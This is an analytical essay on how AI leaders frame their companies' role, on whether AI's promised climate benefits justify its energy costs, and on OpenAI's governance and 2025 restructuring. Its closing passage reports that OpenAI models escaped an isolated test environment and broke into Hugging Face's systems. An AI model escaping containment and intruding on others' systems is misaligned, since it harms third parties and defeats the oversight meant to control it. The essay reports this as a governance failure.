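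Barkett's evidence about Amodei is mostly how rarely his essay mentions Anthropic. Barkett counts two mentions (there are at least three) and reads this restraint as a subtler way of putting the company at the centre. That may be right, but frequent praise of Anthropic would have supported the same conclusion. Barkett also says the essay presents the state mainly as a military instrument for AI firms to align with their own interests, whereas Amodei wants democracies to "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world".

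The claim that AI is inevitable is also in some tension with the claim that one company is indispensable. If AI is coming anyway, no particular company is needed to build it, and Amodei himself says that if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast. Anthropic is indispensable only if it would build AI more safely than whoever took its place. That claim is important, and it is much easier to check against the company's conduct than a claim about the direction of history is to check at all.

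### Fourteen texts, sentence by sentence

Héctor Pérez-Urbina of the University of Cambridge tried to make this kind of reading more systematic in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*. The doctrine, as he defines it, is an excessive trust in technology as the best way to solve social problems. He listed 19 people with great power over AI, including chief executives, chief technology officers and venture capitalists. He found 32 eligible articles, blog posts and book chapters and kept 14, dating from 2017 to 2025, two each by Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Hemant Taneja. Musk is missing because he had published nothing that qualified.

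He coded individual sentences. Some codes mark beliefs, such as the belief that technology will bring a near-perfect world or that it is the main cause of progress. Others mark how the author responds to a worry about AI, for example by dismissing it or by proposing a law. Each code counts for or against the doctrine with a weight of one or two, and he adjusted the totals for the text's length. A text's adherence score is its points for the doctrine minus its points against. Its balance score is the smaller of the two totals divided by their sum, so 0 means completely one-sided and 0.5 means evenly divided. A text with 10 points for the doctrine and 5 against would score 5 for adherence and 0.33 for balance.

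Ten of the 14 texts combined a utopian future with technology as the driver of progress. On average, the texts leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but they varied widely. The highest scores went to Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, Andreessen's manifesto, a 2024 essay by Khosla, who runs a venture capital firm, and a 2025 post by Pichai, the chief executive of Google. The texts most opposed to the doctrine were Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy and a 2024 article on containing AI by Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI.

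Pérez-Urbina places *Machines of Loving Grace* in a milder category he calls "benign techno-optimism", whose writers hope for almost miraculous results from technology but insist that laws, institutions and human values have to steer it. He considers the essay one of the clearest alternatives to the structure that Barkett found in both it and Altman's essay. Pérez-Urbina is more convincing here, because his method could detect differences between Altman and Amodei, while Barkett was mainly looking for what they had in common. But Pérez-Urbina adds that the benign version might be a more sophisticated way of keeping the industry in charge.

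His evidence for change over time is weaker. He reports that opinion polarised after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, with the most extreme scores in both directions coming from late 2023 onwards, and that five of the seven authors moved towards the doctrine. For several of the traits he measured, four of the five highest-scoring texts came from after the launch. But so did ten of the 14 texts overall, so we would expect three or four of any top five to come from that period by chance.

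Only Khosla and Pichai wrote one text before ChatGPT and one after it. Both moved sharply towards the doctrine. In 2020 Pichai wrote in the *Financial Times* about why AI needed regulation, and in 2025 he welcomed a "golden age of innovation". Other comparisons mostly reflect a change of topic. For example, Amodei's score rose from a speech about safety rules to an essay about benefits. Pérez-Urbina himself warns that the audience and the occasion may explain such differences better than a change in the author's views.

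### Could any essay pass?

Under this scoring, an author gains a point towards the doctrine for mentioning outside criticism, and also for rebutting a criticism, whether or not the rebuttal is correct. Admitting a danger counts one point against the doctrine, but proposing a technical fix counts two points for it. An author who does both therefore scores worse than one who never mentions the danger, even though technical fixes, such as seat belts in cars, are often right.

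Pérez-Urbina found that in 13 of the 14 texts, the author acknowledged a risk and then managed, justified or resolved it in a way that favoured technology. The exception was Andreessen's manifesto, which acknowledged no risks and was among the most extreme texts in the set. It seems, then, that an executive who writes about a risk could avoid this criticism only by naming the risk and saying nothing more about it. The criticism might also apply to Pérez-Urbina's own paper, which proposes an AI tool to detect the doctrine in other people's speech and then says the tool is not meant as a technological fix.

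Finding these four moves in a text shows how the author asks for trust, but gives no reason to think the trust is misplaced. A doctor campaigning to eradicate smallpox in the 1960s could have made all four, and she would have been right. She could have said that she was no dreamer, that medicine had been heading this way since the first vaccine, that the vaccine had side effects but was well worth it, and that success would take a large international programme of the kind she worked for.

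Two essays are also a small sample. Barkett argues that rivals have good reasons to write differently, so the resemblance between Altman's and Amodei's essays must come at least partly from the position their companies share. But chief executives often write for the public about the good their products may do, and the essays may share the conventions of that genre. Amodei could also have read Altman's essay before publishing his own. Barkett grants that imitation and market pressure may explain part of the resemblance. The best way to separate these explanations would be to find a company in the same position whose leader wrote differently, but he says no other company is in quite that position.

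A simpler account is that talk of inevitability keeps a company's valuation high, and talk of humanity keeps regulators friendly. Barkett accepts this but adds that the essays also help to create the role of humanity's authorised steward, which the AI leaders who wrote them then appear to fill naturally. The difference matters for policy because disclosure rules might address a public relations strategy but would do little about a role that everyone had come to accept, although it is unclear whether anyone has accepted this one.

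Neither study measured the effect on readers, as both papers state; that would take surveys or experiments on how messages change opinion. The press did not simply defer to the companies. When Altman's essay came out, Axios reminded its readers that AI still made things up, behaved unpredictably and cost a great deal to run. Quartz described Amodei's 2026 essay as a warning delivered "from a podium built out of venture capital". Journalists could easily spot a commercial interest, but outsiders find it much harder to contest a company's forecast of what its unreleased models will do. That advantage probably gives the companies more authority than their wording does. A commercial interest in a forecast does not make it wrong, and several that sounded like salesmanship in 2024, particularly about mathematics and programming, have held up well.

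### What the two men wrote next about power

Barkett's essays date from 2024. Since then, Altman and Amodei have both written a good deal about concentrated power, including their own.

In *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) said that OpenAI believed in "trending more towards individual empowerment" as AGI came closer. In February 2026 he told the India AI Impact Summit that most of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside data centres by the end of 2028. *By 2028, Intelligence May Shift to Data Centres* (Sharma) reports that Altman said the forecast could be wrong, and that he used it to argue for spreading AI widely instead of concentrating control. Two months later, in OpenAI's statement of principles, he warned of a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. He wrote that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny" and that AI labs should not make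 the key decisions alone, but he did not name a decision that OpenAI would hand over.

Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came closer to doing so that June in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They called for an international organisation that could help the world slow the most advanced AI development when safety required it. Their proposal suggests that they think people can slow AI, which differs greatly from presenting the Intelligence Age as the next in a series.

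Amodei has been blunter about companies. In his January essay, he warns that AI firms could use their products to brainwash their users, a passage highlighted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He also doubts that ordinary corporate governance is adequate, and suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, let single individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, or turn their products into propaganda for themselves. In February, Fortune (2026) reported, he said on a podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI, which had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident".

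By June 2026 Amodei thought that the modest measures he had favoured, such as transparency laws and export controls, were "not enough". According to The Decoder, he also called the public's concern justified and rejected the idea that the industry merely had a public relations problem. Anthropic filed a draft for a stock market listing the same month.

These texts fit Barkett's description less well than the essays of 2024. He complained that the companies never appeared as commercial actors with their own interests. Amodei now discusses AI and chip companies with trillions of dollars in revenue and argues for higher taxes on the resulting fortunes, and Altman discusses OpenAI's spending. It seems fairer to judge these texts by what each man offers to give up than to dismiss them as the prophet's disclaimer on a larger scale, as a determined critic could. Unlike a declaration in favour of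 empowerment, a promise not to stockpile weapons or an outside body with the power to slow OpenAI down would limit a company if anyone enforced it.

The two leaders disagree more than a shared "architecture" would suggest. Later in 2026 Altman criticised people so frightened of losing control of AI that they would trade away "a lot of liberty for safety", which SiliconANGLE took as a reference to Amodei. Altman would counter concentrated power mainly by giving people access to AI. He and Pachocki want everyone on Earth to have a "personal AGI", which they compare to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. Farm cooperatives later brought power to much of the countryside, and their users owned the lines and elected the board. Altman and Pachocki do not propose that users of a personal AGI own the infrastructure or elect the board.

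## Does the promise that AI will help the climate win acceptance for its costs?

The promise that AI will help solve climate change is easier to study than the broad visions in Altman's and Amodei's essays. AI's costs are visible in power stations and electricity bills, several researchers have tried to estimate its benefits for the climate, and a team of economists has tested how Americans react to the promise.

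Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made a bold version of this promise in a 2024 interview at an American think tank. Asked whether the industry could meet AI's energy demand and still respect climate goals, he replied that the world would miss the goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it", according to ITPro's *‘We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway’*. He accepted that AI's energy needs would be a problem, but said, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

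The first part of this argument is weak because every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming, so a tonne emitted after the world has missed a target does just as much harm as one emitted before. The second part is a bet, and most of the people who would suffer the worst heat and flooding if it failed have no say in it. Schmidt also gave only two options, but a company can build AI and pay for new clean power to run it.

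Schmidt did not say how much AI might save. Google had already published a number.

### Where Google's figure came from

On 20 November 2023, shortly before the COP28 climate summit in Dubai, Google executives Matias and Brandt (2023) announced in *Accelerating climate action with AI* that AI could mitigate 5 to 10% of global greenhouse gas emissions. They were introducing a report by Google and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which said this could be achieved by 2030 with "currently proven" technology. A month later, Brandt and Lesser (2023), of Google and BCG, wrote in *Fortune* that enabling this technology through policy might be "one of the most impactful climate actions we can take today".

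The clean-energy analyst Ketan Joshi traced the percentage back through the references. The joint report, *Accelerating Climate Action with AI* (Dannouni, Deutscher and colleagues, 2023), credits a 2021 BCG study, which is a short article on BCG's website called *Reduce Carbon and Costs with the Power of AI*. In it, Degot, Duranton and colleagues wrote that "in our experience with clients" AI can cut emissions by 5 to 10%. They then applied that range to global emissions of about 53 billion tonnes a year, which gave a saving of 2.6 to 5.3 billion tonnes "if AI were applied to all emissions". They didn't give a date for this.

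The article describes two clients, and neither cut its emissions by 5%. A steelmaker cut its emissions by 3%, or about 230,000 tonnes a year, after BCG installed software that used thousands of sensors to control production. Degot and colleagues explain that this company was already quite efficient, and expect other steelmakers to do better. The other client, a large European oil and gas company, cut its emissions by 1 to 1.5%, or 3,500 to 5,500 tonnes a year. Those numbers imply a total of only about 350,000 tonnes, far less than a large oil company emits, so the percentage probably covers one part of its operations. The percentage also leaves out the emissions from burning the oil and gas, which the new system helped the company produce with fewer interruptions.

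A consultant's experience is a reasonable basis for a first guess, but BCG's clients had chosen to pay for this kind of help, so they are a poor guide to what AI could do for cattle farms or household boilers. The guess also came to sound more certain as people repeated it, without anyone having to lie. Dannouni and colleagues called it an estimate from a study, and Google's representatives later introduced it with the words "research shows".

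Google kept using the figure. The Independent's *Google blames AI for growing emissions that threaten its climate goals* reports that it appeared in the company's 2024 environmental report, which also disclosed that Google's own emissions had risen 48% since 2019. In April 2025 Google used the figure again in a policy roadmap for the European Union.

### An audit of 154 claims

Joshi went on to check many more claims of this kind in *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026). He took eight prominent sources: four from Microsoft, one from Google, two chapters of a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, and an academic paper. In them he found 154 separate claims that some use of AI reduces emissions. For each claim, he recorded the type of AI and the evidence the source cited.

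Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research. Another 29% cited company publications, 8% cited other sources such as news media or campaign groups, and 36% cited nothing. Even the IEA sometimes relied on weak sources, such as a cost-estimating company's website for the claim that AI can prevent up to half of the waste in building materials. Joshi found no primary evidence for the claim there.

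More importantly for the argument about costs, Joshi also classed 150 of the 154 claims as "traditional" AI, such as software that forecasts wind or spots trees in satellite images. The other four concerned general chatbots and similar consumer products, and all came from a guide that Microsoft published in 2023. One of them, that an AI assistant helps programmers write code up to 55% faster, does not concern emissions.

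The savings therefore come mostly from small systems, while much of the growth in electricity use comes from large ones. In forecasts by the equipment maker Schneider Electric, which Joshi cites, generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much energy as traditional AI in 2030. People confuse the two because they call both "AI". For example, a factory saves fuel with a small predictive model, and an analyst adds the saving to a total for "AI". A company then cites that total when asked about the power its new data centres need, although most of the new computers will run chatbots and video generators. The joint report by Google and BCG makes this confusion easy because it defines AI to include everything from statistical analysis to large language models.

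David Rolnick, a computer scientist who helped found the field of machine learning for climate, has complained about this sales pitch. He says of helpful AI and energy-intensive AI, "We can have the former without the latter". The journalist Karen Hao compares the pitch to using the benefits of bicycles to justify building rockets because both are transport. Naomi Klein makes much the same objection about medicine and endangered languages, but Joshi has counted the cases.

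His count has weaknesses. The campaign groups that commissioned and published the audit, including Beyond Fossil Fuels and Friends of the Earth US, already opposed the expansion of data centres. Their press release, CAAD's *Big Tech's AI Climate Hoax*, calls 74% of the claims "unproven", but Joshi found only that 74% did not cite published academic papers, and a claim can be true without a citation. He accepts that many of the examples include real, measured reductions.

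Some of the best evidence comes from companies. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google executives, describes a trial with American Airlines on 2,400 transatlantic flights. Google's software predicted where planes would leave contrails, the thin clouds that cause roughly a third of aviation's warming. Flights that followed its advice formed 62% fewer contrails than a control group. That figure excludes flights that were meant to follow the advice but did not, so the reduction across a whole airline would be smaller. Even so, a trial with a control group is much better evidence than a consultant's impression.

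Joshi also counted claims rather than tonnes of emissions saved, so a huge saving in one of the four claims about chatbots would have counted no more than a claim about a single office building. He included language models with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports, in the traditional group. Developers often build such tools on large general models, so the line between the two groups isn't always clear.

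That line may blur further. General models now write much of the world's new software, presumably including some that runs factories and power grids. They could also help to discover better batteries or make fusion work, the sort of breakthrough Schmidt seems to have had in mind. Dannouni and colleagues left such breakthroughs out of their estimate, and an audit of existing claims cannot rule them out. But somebody would still have to test a new battery, build the factories and sell it, while data centres kept using electricity.

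Google's own accounts show another way to give AI too much credit. The company says that five of its products helped others avoid 26 million tonnes of emissions in 2024, more than twice the 11.5 million tonnes it emitted itself. One Google product maps rooftops suitable for solar panels, and the company has linked it to a saving of 6 million tonnes. Joshi found in the footnotes that this figure was everything the panels on those roofs would save, even though many of the owners would surely have installed panels without Google's map. If the 6 million tonnes are part of the 26 million, as seems likely, the total is too high by an unknown amount.

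### What AI could save and what data centres use

Better estimates than BCG's now exist. In their 2026 paper, Google's executives cite a 2025 study by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues, some of them from a consultancy. Stern's team estimated that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 through its use in power, food and transport. (Google's executives and Joshi both say the study appeared in *Nature*, but it appeared in *npj Climate Action*, a less prominent journal from the same publisher.) The range is close to BCG's, but for a date five years later. A saving that large would require people to change how they eat and travel, which software can only encourage.

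The IEA's estimate is lower. In 2025 it calculated that widespread use of existing AI applications could save 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, according to *Digital Transformation*, an article in the oil and gas trade magazine OGN. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) puts the saving at about 5% of energy-related emissions. The saving would be nearly five times what the agency expected data centres to emit in 2035.

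The comparison favours AI, but the saving of 1.4 billion tonnes would follow only if companies and households adopted the technology widely, whereas the emissions from data centres are what the IEA expects on current trends. The agency's *AI and climate change* says that there is currently no momentum towards such adoption, and that the savings could be marginal even in 2035. It also warns of rebound effects, in which a saving leads people to consume more. Self-driving cars, for example, could draw passengers away from buses and trains.

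The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) gives more recent figures for the costs. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and those built mainly for AI used 50% more. Data centres accounted for about 1.7% of world consumption, which was 28,600 terawatt-hours according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The agency expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of world consumption, and their emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions.

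These are modest shares of a very large total, and they include ordinary computing such as file storage and video streaming. Joshi cites an estimate that AI alone caused between 33 and 80 million tonnes of emissions in 2025. The range is wide partly because the big technology companies do not publish how much electricity their AI uses. They could presumably calculate this, since Google has published a figure for a single chatbot query.

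The energy needed for a given AI task is falling by at least a factor of ten a year. The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. But generating video or running an AI agent, a program that works through a long task by itself, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query. People are increasingly using both.

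Much of the new power will come from gas. Developers in the United States often wait years for a grid connection, so some plan to build gas generators on site. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of these could be supplying data centres by 2030, mostly in America. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large power station. Worldwide orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. About a fifth of the American on-site projects have started clearing land or building, so many of the rest may never be built. Those that are completed could burn gas for decades.

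On these figures, achieving about a quarter of the IEA's possible savings would cancel out all the emissions from data centres in 2035, which seems feasible. But this comparison doesn't show whether to build another data centre for chatbots, because most of the savings come from applications that already exist and need little computing power. The world could have those savings without the new data centre. The decision should rest on how much the new data centre would add to the savings, which neither Google's figure nor the IEA's measures.

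AI could also raise energy use by making the economy grow faster. The IEA estimates that this could add 1 to 4% to world energy demand in 2035. It puts the possible energy savings from well-documented uses of AI at 13 exajoules, or 3% of the energy that final users consume. The two estimates rest on different assumptions, but they are about the same size, so the growth could use up the savings. People would still benefit from being richer, but that isn't the climate benefit the companies promised.

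Energy companies have been slow to adopt AI that could help the climate. Those that the IEA surveyed named a lack of digital skills as the biggest obstacle, and many also have fragmented data and worry about cyberattacks. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* contrasts this slow adoption with the investment in data centres. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects them to invest 75% more in 2026.

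In an article for the Italian energy site RiEnergia, IEA authors judge that fears of AI supercharging climate change are overstated, and so are hopes that AI alone will solve it. That seems right for the world as a whole, but it is less reassuring for a country like Ireland, where, according to a researcher Joshi cites, data centres are a material risk to the national carbon budget.

### Does hearing the promise change people's minds?

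Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested the effect of the promise that AI will help the climate by randomly assigning 2,142 Americans to read a hopeful text, a worrying text or nothing. Half of the texts cited a scientist and half cited the news, but the source made almost no difference.

The hopeful text said that AI could reduce buildings' energy use by about 8% by 2050, and that together with efficiency policies and low-carbon power it could cut their carbon emissions by up to 90%. Most of the 90% would come from the policies and the clean power, but a hurried reader could easily credit AI with all of it, as with Google's solar panels. The worrying text compared AI's electricity use to that of whole countries, saying that adding AI to every Google search would take 29.2 terawatt-hours a year, as much as Ireland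 uses. That 2023 figure now looks much too high for simple queries, given the IEA's estimate of less than 4 terawatt-hours for all internet searches.

Everyone then answered questions on scales from -100 to 100. The table shows how many points each text moved the average answer, compared with people who had read nothing.

| Question | Hopeful text | Worrying text |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for the environment? | +20.5 | -29.4 |
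| Should government subsidise AI-enabled heating and cooling? | +15.4 | -6.3 |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental rules? | -4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Will you use chatbots more in the next six months? | -0.6 (not significant) | -9.3 |
| Are you likely to buy a chatbot subscription? | +8.0 | -4.1 (not significant) |

The hopeful text clearly changed what people believed. It also increased their support for subsidies, although the subsidies were for the technology it had just praised. It had much less effect on their support for regulation. The abstract reports that positive messages lowered this support, but the drop of 4.2 points was not significant at the usual 5% level, even on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass. People who had read nothing gave an average answer of about 42, which is well in favour of stricter rules and would still be so after a drop of 4 points.

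This doesn't fit well with the theory that hope protects companies from regulation. People seem able to believe that a technology is good for the environment and still want rules for the companies that make it. Many people similarly value medicines and want drug companies to be regulated.

The result for subscriptions fits Joshi's argument better. A text about efficient buildings made people say they were more likely to pay for a chatbot, an unrelated product. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people group both technologies under the label "AI". If so, customers share the confusion that Joshi found in company reports, and praise for AI that saves energy in buildings can help to sell chatbots.

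That would be an important finding if it held up, but the evidence is weak. It came from one of many secondary questions, and among that many, one or two will usually show an apparent effect by chance. The same text did not make people expect to use chatbots more, which is odd if it had improved their view of chatbots. Another experiment could easily check this by describing the thermostat's software without using the word "AI".

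The experiment has other limits. People answered immediately after reading, so nobody knows whether the effects lasted a week. The economists recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Nearly a fifth already paid for a chatbot, so the group was probably keener on AI than Americans in general. People could also say they might buy something without having to spend any money.

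More importantly, no participant read about both the costs and the promise. Schmidt admitted that AI's energy needs were a problem and then offered AI as the answer. To test whether that works, researchers would have to tell every participant about a real cost, such as a new gas plant near their homes, and tell only half of them that AI will help the climate. If that half objected less, the promise would have made the cost more acceptable. Brodeur and colleagues show that the promise can improve people's opinion of AI, but they don't test whether it makes people more willing to accept the costs.

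Outside the experiment, hopeful talk about AI has not stopped many people from wanting regulation or opposing data centres. In a 2026 Annenberg survey, 65% of respondents said that government had done too little to regulate AI. They may have been thinking more about jobs or children's safety than carbon, and they might have been even more worried without years of optimistic announcements. The IEA reports that communities are increasingly resisting data centres, often because of electricity prices and the environment. In February 2026, people in Johor, a fast-growing data-centre hub in Malaysia, protested about the industry's water use.

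### Who needs persuading?

Perhaps the promise doesn't have to persuade the public. Google and BCG addressed their report to policymakers, business leaders and people who work on climate policy, and released it just before governments met to discuss emissions. They asked for easier data sharing, investment in skills and more use of AI in public services. These requests are closer to the subsidy in the experiment than to a call for weaker rules, and the hopeful text's larger effect on policy views was on support for that subsidy.

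Some governments and utilities have accepted costs. Joshi reports that American utilities cite demand from data centres when they miss climate targets or keep coal plants open. In Australia, the Climate Change Authority recommended weaker targets for 2035, partly because of data centres. But these decisions were responses to demand for electricity. Officials may have believed that AI would later offset the emissions, or they may only have wanted to avoid power shortages. Joshi does not present evidence that the promise of climate benefits persuaded them.

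The theory fits the United States particularly poorly. Most of the planned on-site gas is there, and President Trump's administration has supported data centres while opposing climate policy. A promise to cut emissions can't have done much to persuade it. Economic growth and competition with China are more likely reasons for its support, and companies make promises about those too.

Investors need the climate promise even less, since most would presumably keep funding data centres even if Google stopped mentioning emissions. The promise probably matters more to investment funds with climate commitments, customers who have to report their suppliers' emissions, and the companies' own staff. It may matter most in the European Union, where climate targets are law and where Google was still using the old BCG figure in 2025. These are guesses, though, and need the same kind of evidence as guesses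 about the public.

Google's executives no longer present AI's net benefit to the environment as automatic. They write that AI's environmental benefits will "vastly outweigh its costs" if people develop and use it responsibly, but that "success is not guaranteed". They hope Google's products will help others cut emissions by a billion tonnes a year by 2030. Even if all 26 million tonnes of savings they report for 2024 were real, reaching a billion would require multiplying them by nearly 40 in six years.

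Google has made a more concrete promise to people who pay electricity bills. In early 2026 it signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, and it says this shows that energy use can grow without customers having to pay for it. Households can check that promise on their monthly bills, unlike a claim about a share of the world's emissions in 2035.

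## What became of AI projects that promised to benefit everyone?

Some AI projects have promised everyone far more than Google's pledge on electricity bills. OpenAI said it would build AI for all of humanity. World, an identity project Altman co-founded, hoped to open a path to a universal income. Companies that copied millions of books without permission have argued that the public benefits from what they built with them. Courts and regulators have now examined all three, and have had to decide which promises the companies were obliged to keep.

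### OpenAI's promise and its need for money

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit that would develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would encourage researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. Altman and Musk co-chaired it, and they and several other backers committed $1 billion.

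The founders expected this promise of openness to attract researchers. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk that the organisation should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed. Sutskever also wrote that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, so the email doesn't prove bad faith.

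OpenAI received roughly $130 million in donations, far less than the $1 billion its backers had committed. In 2019 it announced a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computers and staff (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Their paperwork opened with a warning that the mission came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in the company, and those directors couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

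In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI argued that it needed outside capital. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had asked him to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied that GPT-3, released in 2020, had needed over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. It argued that without outside money, companies with no charitable mission would overtake it, and AGI would end up in the hands of a few powerful people. It said many investors had already turned it down because of its unusual structure, and others had invested only on condition that the structure change.

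Most of this is persuasive, but one figure is hard to believe. The letter puts the cost of developing GPT-3 in the billions, although OpenAI had raised little more than one billion dollars by then. Still, the companies with the leading models all spend many billions, and no organisation funded by donations has kept up with them.

The need for capital doesn't determine how much investors should get, though, or show that OpenAI had to be among the leaders. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build beneficial AGI. It also said it had to be "on the cutting edge" to have any influence. The case for raising ever more money depends on OpenAI's own judgement that it needed to be a leader.

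Karen Hao gives a much harsher account in *Empire of AI* (2025), which draws on more than 300 interviews. She compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires, which took land and labour while claiming to bring civilisation. She argues that OpenAI's mission rallied talented people, drew in money and disarmed objections. In her account, the mission was also vague enough that the leaders could use it to justify first publishing everything and later keeping their research secret.

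Hao also describes Kenyan workers whom a contractor, Sama, paid less than $2 an hour to read accounts of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter. This is good evidence of extraction but weaker evidence that the mission caused it, because Facebook used the same contractor in Nairobi to moderate posts without promising AGI. Hao's figures also need some care. She overstated a planned Chilean data centre's water use relative to the local population's by a factor of about a thousand, because of a mix-up of units that she later corrected.

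### A board that could dismiss its chief executive

The nonprofit's directors had complete formal control of OpenAI. In November 2023 they used it to fire Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's money and computers, offered them jobs. Altman returned within days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to fire him, lost their seats.

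OpenAI's letter describes a "wave of support" and calls it outrageous to suggest that employees were protecting their shares. But many employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. They may also have admired Altman or distrusted a board that explained itself badly. A law firm's review later concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

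Whatever the employees' motives, the board's legal power turned out to be weak. The American officials who took over the Panama project could replace its leaders because the workers and the money stayed. OpenAI's directors risked losing both, which would have left the nonprofit in control of a company with very few employees.

### What the 2025 restructuring changed

In late 2024 OpenAI went further and proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates, objected. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

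In October 2025 OpenAI settled for a compromise. Its business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints those directors and can remove them. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation owned 26% of the company when the deal closed, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%.

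The restructuring also removed the caps on profits. Whether the Foundation gained or lost depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that investors and employees could have claimed at most $1 trillion under the old caps. If the company returned $10 trillion, the Foundation would have received $9 trillion under the caps, but its 26% stake would bring it only $2.6 trillion. If the company returned $1 trillion, the Foundation might have received very little under the caps, whereas now it would get $260 billion. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would narrow the gap in the $10 trillion case. Even so, the Foundation gave up the most if AGI creates enormous wealth, which is the future OpenAI was founded to prepare for.

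In return, the attorneys general obtained enforceable duties. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors must consider only the mission, not investors' profits, when deciding on safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release even if the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute.

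The memorandum has gaps. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to change the company's mission or to lose its sole right to appoint directors. The notice requirement does not let the state block these changes, although the attorney general could still sue under charity law. The nonprofit's control also comes from a special class of shares that its board may choose to give up. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) points out that these shares would let the Foundation control the company's board even after selling its 26% stake. That protects the mission from a shortage of money, but it could also leave a charity running a huge company in which it had no financial interest.

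The table sets out what became of OpenAI's main commitments.

| Commitment | Where OpenAI made it | Who could enforce it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share research and patents | Founding announcement, 2015 | Probably nobody | OpenAI now keeps much of its research secret |
| No private gain from the nonprofit | Certificate of incorporation, 2015 | Attorneys general | Still applies to the nonprofit, but the company below it pays investors and staff |
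| Help a safer rival that is close to AGI, instead of competing | Charter, 2018 | Probably nobody outside OpenAI | Still in the charter, with little sign of how OpenAI would apply it |
| Limit investors' returns | Investor agreements, 2019 | The nonprofit's board | Removed in 2025 |
| Consider only the mission in safety decisions | Company charter and memorandum, 2025 | California's attorney general | In force, but critics doubt that OpenAI complies |

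The best-known commitment is the statement in OpenAI's charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". In law, a fiduciary duty is a strict obligation to act in someone else's interest, like the one a trustee owes to a child. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, doubts that a duty to so many people can bind anyone. Donors and beneficiaries can't sue to enforce a charity's purpose, so that job falls mainly to attorneys general. Shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, but they have little reason to, and Delaware's courts have not yet defined how directors should balance purpose and profit.

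OpenAI has also revised its official mission several times. The version in its 2016 and 2017 tax filings included helping the world build safe AI and spreading the benefits as evenly as possible, but the current one doesn't mention safety (Fortune, 2026). Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit management, told Fortune that this omission would make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. The memorandum partly addresses his concern because it imposes safety duties regardless of the mission statement.

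### Has the nonprofit used its power?

There is some evidence that it has. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, reports this testimony and credits OpenAI for it.

The same critics say the committee failed in a much more serious case. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but decided they didn't need to stop it. Not For Private Gain asks whether anyone told the committee about earlier escapes. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaign found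 no public sign that they have their own staff to oversee the company.

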